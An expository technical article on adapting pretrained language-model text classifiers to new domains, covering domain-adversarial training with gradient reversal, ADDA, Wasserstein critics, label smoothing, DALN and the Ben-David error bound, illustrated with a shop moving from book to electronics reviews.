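# Domain-Adversarial Training and Latent Perturbation for Adapting Language-Model Classifiers to New Data

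## The problem: a classifier trained on one kind of text and used on another

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with differences between the data a model is trained on and the data it is then used on. Such differences are common in text classification, which sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative, spam or not spam, and human-written or machine-written. Most text classifiers now start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on a very large body of general text, so a few thousand labelled examples are usually enough to make them accurate. Their accuracy often falls when the topic, the style or the writers change.

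Suppose an online shop has labelled several thousand book reviews as positive or negative and trained a classifier that does well on new book reviews. The shop then starts selling electronics and receives thousands of unlabelled electronics reviews. Book reviews are the *source domain*, the kind of text that has labels, and electronics reviews are the *target domain*, the kind the shop will now use the classifier on. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) studied this problem on product reviews in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. They explained that it keeps arising because people express sentiment differently in different domains, and labelling reviews from every domain is impractical.

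Two linked methods use the unlabelled electronics reviews, and neither needs electronics labels. In domain-adversarial training, a researcher trains the classifier against a domain discriminator, a small classifier that predicts which domain a text came from, so that book and electronics reviews get similar internal vectors. In latent perturbation, the researcher uses the discriminator's gradient to move a book review's vectors slightly towards those of electronics reviews, then trains the classifier on the changed copy.

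The accuracy that adaptation can recover depends heavily on the pair of domains. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 10,000 Amazon product reviews and averaged the results of eight runs. Its F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was 0.938 on other Amazon reviews, 0.904 on hotel reviews, 0.882 on film reviews and 0.720 on tweets. About half of the 0.22 drop from Amazon reviews to tweets comes from tweets being harder to classify, since even BERT trained on tweets reached only 0.826 on them. The other half, about 0.11, comes from training on the wrong kind of text, and only this half is a fair target for adaptation.

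The problem persists with newer models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, on abstracts by GPT 5.4, which came out in March 2026. Pangram flagged only 34.0% of them as fully or partly AI-written, after near-perfect results on older models. Its developers had trained it before this target domain existed. Its detection rate rose considerably after an update in May.

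### From text to label

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its label. The researcher has $n$ labelled source texts, $D_S = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, drawn from a distribution $p_S(x,y)$, and $m$ unlabelled target texts, $D_T = \{x_j\}$, drawn from $p_T(x)$.

A tokeniser first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, its *token embedding*, which has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $E(x)$. The matrix passes through a series of hidden layers (twelve in BERT base), each of which recomputes every token's vector from all the vectors in the layer below. The vector for "light" in "light reading" therefore differs from the one in "the light stopped working". After the last layer, a pooling step reduces the rows to one vector, either by taking the row of a marker at the start of the text or by averaging.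 This pooled vector $z = f(x; \theta_f)$ is the *representation* of the text, and the network $f$ with weights $\theta_f$ is the *encoder*.

The *label head* is usually a single linear layer with weights $\theta_y = (W, b)$. It turns $z$ into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y = k \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)_k .$$

Training on the source labels means choosing weights that make the correct labels probable:

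$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A classifier trained with this loss and nothing else is the *source-only baseline*. The electronics reviews play no part in it.

### What the researcher trains and what stays frozen

Minimizing the loss above updates all the parameters of the encoder and the head, which is called full fine-tuning. Long, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained BERT this way in *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute for larger models, and there are three common ways to train far fewer parameters.

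An *adapter* is a small set of new weights trained while the encoder's own weights stay fixed. The LoRA method adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a large frozen one. *RoIt-XMASA* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on unlabelled Romanian and Italian reviews of books, films and music, with ordinary language modelling as the only task. The sentiment F1 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on Romanian rose by 5.67 points. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) instead use "adapter" to mean a small network of about 6.3 million weights that turns a frozen model's output into a new vector.

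A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of trainable vectors placed before the token embeddings of a frozen model. *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models* (Guo and Yu, 2022) reports that soft prompts perform almost as well as full fine-tuning when the model is large enough.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen model. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) trained probes on a frozen Qwen model's activations for film-review sentences or tweets, then applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews.

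The choice of which weights to train limits what adaptation can do, because a discriminator's gradient can only change trainable weights. With a bare probe, the representation $z$ is fixed, so training cannot bring the book vectors and the electronics vectors closer together. If the model stays frozen, a trainable component is needed between it and the discriminator, as in the set-up of Tran and colleagues.

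The same architecture determines where a *latent perturbation* can go. Words are discrete, so they can't be changed by a small amount, but vectors can. A researcher can add a small vector $\delta$ to the token embeddings, giving $E(x) + \delta$, to the hidden vectors after some middle layer, or to the pooled vector, giving $z + \delta$. In each case $\delta$ may be no longer than a radius $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually find it by projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a gradient step that raises a loss and then projects the result back into the allowed ball. Long and colleagues perturb the embeddings. They considered masking domain-specific words instead, but found it hard to pick the right words in a complicated sentence without damaging its meaning.

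Embeddings can be perturbed even when the model's weights are frozen, because the gradient can still flow back through layers that the optimiser doesn't update. Tran and colleagues, however, computed each text's vector once and stored it. This caching is fast, but it leaves no path back to the tokens, so a perturbation can only be applied to the stored vector or in a later layer.

### Three kinds of shift

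The joint distribution of texts $x$ and labels $y$ factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes the main kinds of shift by which factor changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of texts differs between the source and target domains, $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, but the labelling $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Electronics reviewers write "stopped charging after a week", a phrase that hardly ever appears in a book review. Any reader would call it negative in either kind of review. A classifier trained on book reviews gets it wrong only because it saw few examples like it in training, and one classifier could in principle be right on both domains.

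Under *label shift* the class shares change, $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, while the texts within each class keep their distribution $p(x \mid y)$. This can happen unintentionally with review data. He, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification*, drew Amazon reviews at random and found that about 80% were positive, for both books and electronics. A researcher who trains on a balanced set of book reviews and adapts to electronics reviews as they come in therefore faces a large label shift, even though the share of positive reviews is about the same for both products. In *Weighed Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Analysis* (2019), researchers created the shift deliberately, with 1,000 source reviews in each of three classes and 500, 1,500 and 1,000 in the target.

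Under *concept shift*, the probability of a label given the same text differs between the source and target data: $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$. For example, "unpredictable from start to finish" is praise in a review of a thriller and a complaint in a review of a router. Michel points to toxic language, where a word can be a slur from one speaker and a friendly term from another. Different annotation rules can also cause concept shift, as when one research group counts a three-star review as negative and another counts it as neutral.

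Unlabelled electronics reviews give information about $p_T(x)$ but nothing direct about $p_T(y \mid x)$. Michel notes the extreme case, where every label in the target domain is the reverse of the source label. The texts would look exactly the same, so no method could detect the change without labels. Unsupervised methods therefore have to assume that the labelling rule mostly carries over. This assumption is safer for whole texts than for representations. A full review normally shows whether it is about a thriller or a router. If training removes that information from $z$, the two "unpredictable" reviews may be mapped to the same vector despite having opposite labels, in which case the encoder has created a concept shift that the texts did not have.

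### What the researcher has from the target domain

In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, researchers train on labelled source text and unlabelled target text, which is what the shop has. In *domain generalisation*, they train on several source domains and no target text. Harkare and colleagues used domain-adversarial training this way. They trained on three review or tweet collections and tested on a fourth that they had kept out of training, so the discriminator could only learn to tell the sources apart. Other studies use a few target labels. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) adapts a detector with ten labelled examples per class from the new domain. Guo and Yu class any use of target labels as supervised adaptation, and they warn that it is not always easier than the unsupervised kind, because labelled target sets tend to be small and unlabelled ones large.

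The names that researchers give their set-ups are not a reliable guide to what data they used. Tran and colleagues call their evaluation "zero-shot", but they trained on unlabelled target text, including the examples they later used for testing, as they point out. Harkare and colleagues also write "zero-shot", but they used no target text. Testing on the same unlabelled texts that were used in training is called the *transductive* setting. This is an accepted practice, which the adaptation experiments in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) also follow, but it does not measure how well the shop's classifier will do on next month's reviews.

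Researchers may also use target labels to choose a model's settings. *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (2018) uses 200 labelled target reviews for validation. He et al. tuned two loss weights on target labels for one pair of domains and kept them fixed for the other pairs. This is more careful, but it still assumes that a second labelled domain is available.

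### Two collections of Amazon reviews

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two collections. The two-class benchmark goes back to Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, and the copy on the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face still includes the original one-to-five-star ratings. The three-class collection was built by He and colleagues in 2018. Long and colleagues measured the accuracies below over five runs, using BERT without adaptation.

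| | Two-class benchmark | Three-class collection |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen | books, electronics, beauty, music |
| Labelled reviews per domain | 2,000, balanced | 6,000, balanced |
| Unlabelled target reviews | 20,000 (kitchen: 17,856) | 6,000, natural class shares |
| Three-star reviews | left out | a class of their own, "neutral" |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 33.3% |
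| BERT, mean of 12 domain pairs | 88.74% | 60.74% |
| BERT, books to electronics | 87.18% | 52.25% |

He et al. objected to leaving out neutral reviews because nobody can filter the target domain by label when its labels are unknown, and because removing uncertain cases favours methods that push examples away from the decision boundary. Their collection is closer to what the shop would face. It also leaves far more room for improvement, although some of the 39 points of error probably have little to do with the change of domain. Three-star reviews often mix praise and complaint, and would be hard to classify even for a model trained on electronics reviews.

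Papers build the two-class benchmark in different ways. Long and colleagues leave out the neutral reviews, while the 2018 and 2019 papers with other set-ups put three-star reviews in the negative class. Scores from papers with different rules are not strictly comparable.

### The goal

Write $h$ for a complete classifier, encoder plus label head, and $R_T(h)$ for its error rate on the target domain. Let $h_{\text{src}}$ be the source-only baseline and $h_{\text{ad}}$ the same classifier after adaptation. The goal is

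$$R_T(h_{\text{ad}}) < R_T(h_{\text{src}}), \qquad R_T(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\left[\,h(x) \neq y\,\right].$$

When the inequality runs the other way, the result is *negative transfer*: the shop would have done better to leave the classifier alone.

The baseline has to use the same encoder and the same labelled reviews as the adapted classifier, or the comparison means little. On the two-class benchmark, the unadapted convolutional network of He and colleagues reached 76.20% accuracy when trained on book reviews and tested on electronics reviews. Unadapted BERT reached 87.18% four years later. The two groups may not have tested on identical reviews, but the eleven-point gap is mostly the effect of pretraining. Comparing an adapted BERT with the older network would wrongly attribute the whole gap to adaptation. For books to electronics, an adapted BERT should instead be compared with unadapted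 BERT, which has an error rate of 12.82% on two classes and 47.75% on three.

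## How a domain discriminator pulls two domains together

The shop already knows whether each review in its collection is about a book or an electronic product, and domain-adversarial training uses that label to change the encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) described it in full in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, under the name still used, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). The method aims to make source and target representations harder to tell apart, because this tightens a theoretical bound on target error.

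A DANN keeps the encoder $f$ and the label head from the source-only baseline and adds a domain discriminator $D$ with weights $\theta_d$. The discriminator outputs $D(z)$, the probability that the text came from the source domain. The researcher discards the discriminator after training.

### One training step

Each batch contains as many book reviews as electronics reviews. One step then runs as follows.

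1. **Forward pass.** The encoder turns every review in the batch into a vector $z$. The label head reads the book vectors, and the discriminator reads all of them.
2. **Label loss.** $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the loss of the source-only baseline, $-\log P(y \mid x)$, on the book reviews alone.
3. **Domain loss.** $\mathcal{L}_d$ is $-\log D(z)$ for a book review and $-\log(1 - D(z))$ for an electronics review.
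4. **Backward pass.** Backpropagation computes the gradient of both losses. On its way from the discriminator to the encoder, the domain gradient passes through a *gradient reversal layer*, which multiplies it by $-\lambda$.
5. **Update.** With learning rate $\mu$, each part takes its own step:

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

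Training makes the label head and the discriminator each better at their own task. It also changes the encoder so that the label loss falls and, because of the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, the domain loss rises. With a plus sign, the encoder would make the discriminator's task easier, and book and electronics vectors would move farther apart.

Ganin and colleagues combine the two losses, averaged over the source texts $D_S$ and the target texts $D_T$, in one objective:

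$$E = \underset{D_S}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathcal{L}_y \;-\; \lambda \left( \underset{D_S}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathcal{L}_d + \underset{D_T}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathcal{L}_d \right).$$

Training looks for a *saddle point* of $E$. Write $\phi$ for the weights of the encoder and the label head together. At a saddle point $(\phi^*, \theta_d^*)$, no change to the discriminator alone can raise $E$, and no change to $\phi$ alone can lower it:

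$$E(\phi^*, \theta_d) \;\le\; E(\phi^*, \theta_d^*) \;\le\; E(\phi, \theta_d^*) \qquad \text{for all } \phi \text{ and } \theta_d .$$

Since the domain loss enters $E$ with a minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\theta_d$ means minimising the domain loss.

Standard software minimises a single loss and has no built-in way to search for a saddle point. The reversal layer gets round this with two rules, one for each direction of computation:

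$$\mathrm{GRL}_\lambda(z) = z, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{GRL}_\lambda}{dz} = -\lambda I .$$

No real function satisfies both, because the derivative of the identity is $I$. A program can still apply the first rule in the forward pass and the second in the backward pass, with only a few lines of code. The researcher then minimises $\mathcal{L}_y + \mathcal{L}_d$, with $\mathrm{GRL}_\lambda$ between the encoder and the discriminator. Ganin and Lempitsky correctly print the plus sign, but the 2015 paper prints a minus in the matching formula. Copying the minus would reverse the encoder's gradient twice, so the encoder would learn to separate the domains and the discriminator would learn to misclassify them.

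### The usual schedule for λ

An untrained discriminator produces gradients that are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore start $\lambda$ at 0 and raise it towards 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(-\gamma p)} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the share of training completed. They set $\gamma = 10$ without tuning it, and most later work has kept that value. It makes the rise quick: $\lambda$ is 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. If the shop trains BERT for three epochs on 2,000 book reviews, with 16 of them in each batch, the whole run is 375 steps, and the discriminator has only 75 steps to learn something useful before $\lambda$ reaches 0.76. Ganin and colleagues apply $\lambda_p$ only to the encoder's update. The discriminator trains at full strength from the start, as in the updates above.

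### A worked example

Take an encoder with a single weight, $f = wx$, and let $w = 1$. The discriminator is $\sigma(f)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The source input, a book review, is $x = 2$, and the target input, an electronics review, is $x = -1$, so their features are 2 and −1.

The discriminator gives the book review a probability of 0.881 of being source text, which is a loss of 0.127. It gives the electronics review 0.269, a loss of 0.313. The gradient of the domain loss on $w$ is

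$$\underbrace{-(1 - 0.881)\times 2}_{\text{book}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.269 \times (-1)}_{\text{electronics}} \;=\; -0.238 - 0.269 \;\approx\; -0.51 .$$

The gradient is negative, so ordinary descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises $w$ to 1.051. The features move to 2.10 and −1.05, and the gap between them grows from 3 to 3.15. With reversal and $\lambda = 1$, $w$ falls to 0.949 instead, the features become 1.90 and −0.95, and the gap shrinks to 2.85.

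If the book review is labeled positive and the label head is also $\sigma(f)$, the label loss has a gradient of −0.238 on $w$. The encoder's combined gradient is then $-0.238 + 0.507\lambda$, which is zero at $\lambda = 0.47$. Below that value, $w$ rises and the domains move apart. Above it, $w$ falls and the label head assigns a lower probability to the correct label. On the usual schedule, $\lambda$ reaches 0.47 about a tenth of the way through training.

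The two features coincide only at $w = 0$, where every review gets the same feature, so it can't distinguish praise from complaint. A real encoder has 768 dimensions, so it can flatten the directions that encode the product and keep those that encode the sentiment. It can do this only to the extent that product and sentiment lie in separate directions.

### Where it breaks

The example also shows what happens when the discriminator is too weak or too strong. Let the discriminator be $\sigma(af)$, where a larger slope $a$ makes it more confident, and keep $w$ at 1.

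| Slope $a$ | Domain-loss gradient on $w$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.138 |
| 1 | −0.507 |
| 5 | −0.034 |
| 10 | −0.0005 |

The two features are equally far apart in every row. At slope 0 the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and passes no gradient to the encoder. At slope 10 it is almost always right, so its loss and the gradient that reaches the encoder are both close to zero. As long as the domains are separable, a steeper slope always lowers the domain loss, so training pushes the discriminator towards the bottom of the table. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, warn that the gradient can vanish early in training because the discriminator converges quickly. The shop should expect this too, because book and electronics reviews differ in so much of their vocabulary. Ganin and Lempitsky may have had a similar problem with images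 of digits. Their method raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.1% when they adapted from street-view house numbers to handwritten digits, but it failed when they adapted from handwritten digits to house numbers, where the unadapted network had kept the two domains much further apart.

A weak discriminator is harder to notice because it can look like successful adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation tended to work when the error on source labels was low and the discriminator's error was high. But a discriminator that is too small or trained too little also has a high error, however different the domains are. One check is to train a new classifier to tell the domains apart using the finished representations. Ganin and colleagues did this for product reviews and found that the domains were harder to separate after DANN than after ordinary training.

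Training may never converge, even with a discriminator of the right strength. Suppose $a$ and $w$ both train on the domain loss alone. The loss depends only on the product $aw$, so whenever a step adds some multiple of $w$ to $a$, reversal subtracts the same multiple of $a$ from $w$. The sum $a^2 + w^2$ therefore grows slightly at every step, and the pair spirals outwards around zero. The weight $w$ passes through 0, where the domains coincide, and becomes negative, where they separate again with their sides swapped. In *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar toy model and found no guarantee of convergence when both parts update at once. When the parts take turns, training can converge near the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough.

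The last problem is that the label loss can reward the same features that the domain loss removes, which better optimisation would not fix. "Page-turner" marks a review as positive and also as a book review, so the discriminator's reversed gradient pushes it out of the representation. Losing that word does little harm on electronics reviews, which hardly ever contain it. The harm is much greater if electronics customers complain more often than book customers, because negative sentiment is then itself a clue to the domain, and gradient reversal works against the sentiment signal. Grießhaber, Vu and Maucher (2018), in *Low-Resource Text Classification using Domain-Adversarial Learning*, describe $\lambda$ as setting the balance between the two goals, with high values favouring features that hide the domain and low values favouring features that separate the classes. No value of $\lambda$ achieves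 both goals when the same feature indicates both the class and the domain.

Early results on reviews were correspondingly modest. Ganin and colleagues trained small networks on word counts from Amazon reviews and chose the networks' settings without target labels. Over twelve pairs of domains, mean accuracy was 76.3% with DANN and 76.1% without it. In the shop's case, adapting from books to electronics, DANN lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%.

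### Separate encoders for source and target

In the worked example, a shared weight can match the two features only by erasing the information in both. Tzeng and colleagues remove that restriction with adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), which gives each domain its own encoder. The researcher first trains an encoder and a label head on the source labels, freezes both, and makes a trainable copy of the encoder for the target domain. The discriminator and the target encoder then train in turns until the discriminator can no longer distinguish target vectors from those of the frozen source encoder. At test time, target texts go through the target encoder and then the original label head. In the example, the book feature stays at 2, and the electronics feature can also reach 2 if the target weight moves from 1 to −2.

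ADDA also replaces gradient reversal with swapped domain labels, training the target encoder to minimize $-\log D(z)$ on target texts. With a confident discriminator of slope 10, the reversed gradient on the target weight is 0.00045, while the swapped-label gradient is 10 and points the same way. It is less clear how much this helps in practice, since Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels with a shared encoder and saw no significant improvement. For ADDA as a whole, Tzeng and colleagues report large gains on some image tasks. For transfer between two collections of handwritten digits, accuracy was 57.1% without adaptation, 73.0% with gradient reversal and 90.1% with ADDA.

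The drawback of this freedom is that no label loss acts on the target encoder. The weight of −2 that aligns the two reviews also reverses the order of all target inputs, so the encoder could map positive electronics reviews to the same region as negative book reviews, and the domain loss would be just as high. Tzeng and colleagues rely on the copied weights to start the encoder near a sensible solution. *Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) argues that a good start is not enough, because the target encoder loses its ability to separate the classes during training.

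With BERT the problem is severe. Ryu and Lee (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that ADDA made BERT forget the sentiment task until it classified at random. Their remedy is *distillation*, which trains the target encoder to reproduce the frozen source model's predictions on source texts. If $u^S$ and $u^T$ are the label head's scores from the source and target encoders, the extra loss is

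$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = -\,t^2 \sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u^S/t)_k \, \log \mathrm{softmax}(u^T/t)_k .$$

A high temperature $t$, such as the 20 used for the main results, flattens the probabilities, which keeps the class information without fitting the encoder too closely to the source texts. Across thirty pairs of domains, mean accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 83.3% for unadapted BERT. *DAdEE* (2024) applies the same combination after every layer of a language model. It gives the early layers less weight because they hold general features that adaptation should mostly preserve.

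### A critic that measures distance

The gradient vanishes because the discriminator outputs a probability, which cannot go beyond 0 or 1. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replace the discriminator with a *critic* $c$, which gives each vector an unbounded score. The critic's objective is

$$\max_{c}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D_S} c(f(x)) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in D_T} c(f(x)), \qquad \text{with the slope of } c \text{ at most } 1 .$$

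The maximum is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the vectors in one set would have to move to match the other set. In the worked example, the best critic is $c(z) = z$, which gives $2w - (-w) = 3w$. The gradient on $w$ is 3 however far apart the two features are, so it doesn't shrink as the discriminator's gradient did.

The method needs the slope limit because the critic could otherwise scale up its scores indefinitely. Shen and colleagues enforce it with a penalty, $(\lVert \nabla c(z) \rVert - 1)^2$, computed at the representations and at random points on the lines between source and target vectors. Grießhaber and colleagues instead clip every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. Clipping is simpler, but Shen and colleagues cite evidence that it underuses the critic's capacity and can itself make gradients vanish or explode. Both groups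 train the critic five times for each encoder update, which makes the method slower than DANN.

On the two-class Amazon benchmark, using word counts and a small network, Shen and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 77.84% without adaptation, 80.74% with DANN and 82.43% with the critic. The critic's advantage over DANN is probably real, since it scored higher on all twelve domain pairs. The size of the gains is less certain. Shen and colleagues report each method's best result from a search over settings, which is a more generous rule than Ganin and colleagues used, and DANN gained 2.9 points in their experiments but only 0.2 in Ganin's. CORAL, which matches the covariances of the two domains without an adversary and takes much less compute, reached 82.16%. A critic also does not resolve the conflict with the label loss, because it still pushes the network, more steadily, to remove whatever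 separates the domains, including useful features.

### Softer domain labels

Zhang and colleagues keep the discriminator and change its training labels. A book review no longer counts as 100% source but as, say, 90% source and 10% target. With smoothing parameter $s$, its domain loss becomes

$$-\,s \log D(z) - (1-s)\log(1 - D(z)),$$

and an electronics review gets the mirror image. With $s = 0.9$, an ideal discriminator never outputs more than 0.9 or less than 0.1, so it no longer gains from a steeper and steeper slope. At $s = 0.5$ the two domains have identical labels and the discriminator has nothing to learn. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Stochastic Adversarial Networks for Multi-Domain Text Classification*, use the same device, also to stop over-confident discriminators from producing unstable gradients.

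Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothing can help when source and target vectors do not overlap at all. In that case an ideal discriminator gives a gradient of zero, and increasing $\lambda$ leaves it at zero. They are right about $\lambda$, but the divergence that smoothed training minimises is also constant when the domains do not overlap, so an ideal discriminator still gives no direction. Smoothing more likely helps real discriminators, which are never ideal, by keeping them away from extreme outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, the adversarial gradient was less erratic with smoothing.

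They also tested domain generalisation on text, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On online comments labelled for toxicity, smoothing raised DANN's accuracy on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy from 61.7% to 66.0%. Ordinary training reached 56.0% on that group but had a higher average accuracy, 92.2% against 88.4% for smoothed DANN. On Amazon reviews by reviewers not seen in training, smoothing raised DANN's accuracy from 71.3% to 71.5%, still below the 71.9% of ordinary training.

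To avoid searching for the best $s$, Zhang and colleagues lower it steadily during training, from 1 to one divided by the number of domains. With two domains it ends at 0.5, where the domain signal disappears. The usual schedule for $\lambda$ strengthens that signal during training, so the two schedules partly cancel when used together.

### Using the label head as the discriminator

*Reusing the Task-specific Classifier as a Discriminator* (2022) drops the separate discriminator altogether. A label head trained on source text already behaves differently on the two domains, since it tends to be confident on source texts and less so on target texts. The method, called DALN, turns that difference into the adversarial signal. For a batch of $B$ texts, the label head's probabilities form a matrix with one row per text and one column per class. DALN compares the source matrix $C_s$ with the target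 matrix $C_t$:

$$\mathrm{NWD} = \frac{\lVert C_s \rVert_* - \lVert C_t \rVert_*}{B},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The norm is large when predictions are both confident and spread over the classes. With two reviews and two classes, it is 2 if the head is certain that one is positive and the other negative. It is 1.41 if the head is certain that both are positive, and 1 if it gives 50% to everything. The label head trains to widen the gap between source and target, and the encoder trains, again through a reversal layer, to close it. There is no extra network whose strength the researcher has to balance against the encoder's, and the domains only have to match in ways that affect the predictions.

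In *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification* (November 2026), Kaloga and Kodrasi compared DALN with DANN and with CDAN, a variant of DANN whose discriminator also uses the label head's predictions. The task was to recognise emotions or signs of Parkinson's disease in speech. They froze a large pretrained speech model and trained a small network on top of it, much as Tran and colleagues did with text. The table gives the average change from the unadapted classifier, in percentage points of class-averaged recall for emotions and of accuracy for Parkinson's disease.

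| Shift | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, between English collections (6 pairs) | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Emotions, between languages (12 pairs) | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Emotions, added background noise (7 collections) | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Parkinson's disease, added background noise | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

Between languages, DANN beat the unadapted classifier on only two of the twelve pairs, and on one pair it lost 25.6 points. DALN beat the unadapted classifier on eight pairs but, like DANN, caused negative transfer on others, in its case the remaining four. DALN's lead over DANN was statistically significant in every setting except emotions with added noise. Kaloga and Kodrasi tuned all three methods on source data only, as the shop would have to. These results come from speech, with a frozen encoder and often little data, and may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned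 BERT.

The nuclear norm is also larger when confident predictions are split evenly between classes, which could hurt the shop. For a batch of 32 reviews that the head classifies with certainty, the norm is 8 if half are positive but about 7.5 if 26 are. Closing the gap therefore rewards the encoder for predicting equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If the source is balanced book reviews and the target is electronics reviews that are naturally 80% positive, this would push some positive electronics reviews into the negative class.

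## Why matching representations can lower target error, and when it cannot

A theorem gives reason to expect DANN to work. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a domain where it had no labels to learn from. DANN pushes down two of the three quantities that add up to this limit, but the third can rise at the same time, and the shop can't measure it without electronics labels.

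### The bound

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce, such as all linear label heads on one fixed encoder. For every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) \;+\; J .$$

The *source error* $R_S(h)$ is the share of book reviews that $h$ gets wrong. The shop can estimate it from its own labels.

The *divergence* $d(S,T)$ compares how classifiers behave on the two domains. Take two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ and count how often they disagree on book reviews and how often they disagree on electronics reviews. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates over all pairs:

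$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\, \Pr_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \,\right| .$$

It lies between 0 and 2, and computing it takes no labels.

The *joint error* $J$ belongs to the single classifier that does best on both domains together:

$$J = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ R_S(h') + R_T(h') \right].$$

Ben-David and colleagues write $\lambda$ for this quantity, which is unrelated to the reversal strength $\lambda$ in DANN. If $J$ is large, no classifier in the set is good on both books and electronics, so training on books can't be expected to find one.

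To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. On electronics reviews, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher on electronics reviews than on book reviews. On book reviews, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

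The full theorem has one more term, which covers the uncertainty from estimating the divergence on a limited sample. For a linear head on BERT's 768 numbers, with 20,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, that term is about 3.6 at 95% confidence. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about the shop's classifier, but it is a useful guide to which quantities matter.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

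Nobody can search all pairs of classifiers, so researchers train one classifier to tell the domains apart. They mix equal numbers of book and electronics vectors, train on part of the mixture and measure the error $\epsilon$ on the rest. The *proxy A-distance* is then

$$\hat d_A = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

Ganin and colleagues credit the estimate to *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. A domain error of 50%, the rate expected from guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 40% gives 0.4, 10% gives 1.6, and a perfect domain classifier gives 2. The formula comes from a simpler divergence, which is defined over single classifiers instead of pairs. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of each domain labels 90% of electronics reviews and 10% of book reviews as "electronics". The divergence is twice the difference between these two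 rates, or 1.6.

DANN's discriminator searches for the same gap during training, and its label loss lowers the source error, but nothing in DANN acts on $J$.

The estimate tends to be too low because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a trained domain classifier gives only a lower bound on the divergence, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound. Still, when they trained linear classifiers on word counts from Amazon reviews and tested them on clothing reviews, source domains with a greater estimated distance from clothing led to higher error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, too large to indicate the actual error rate.

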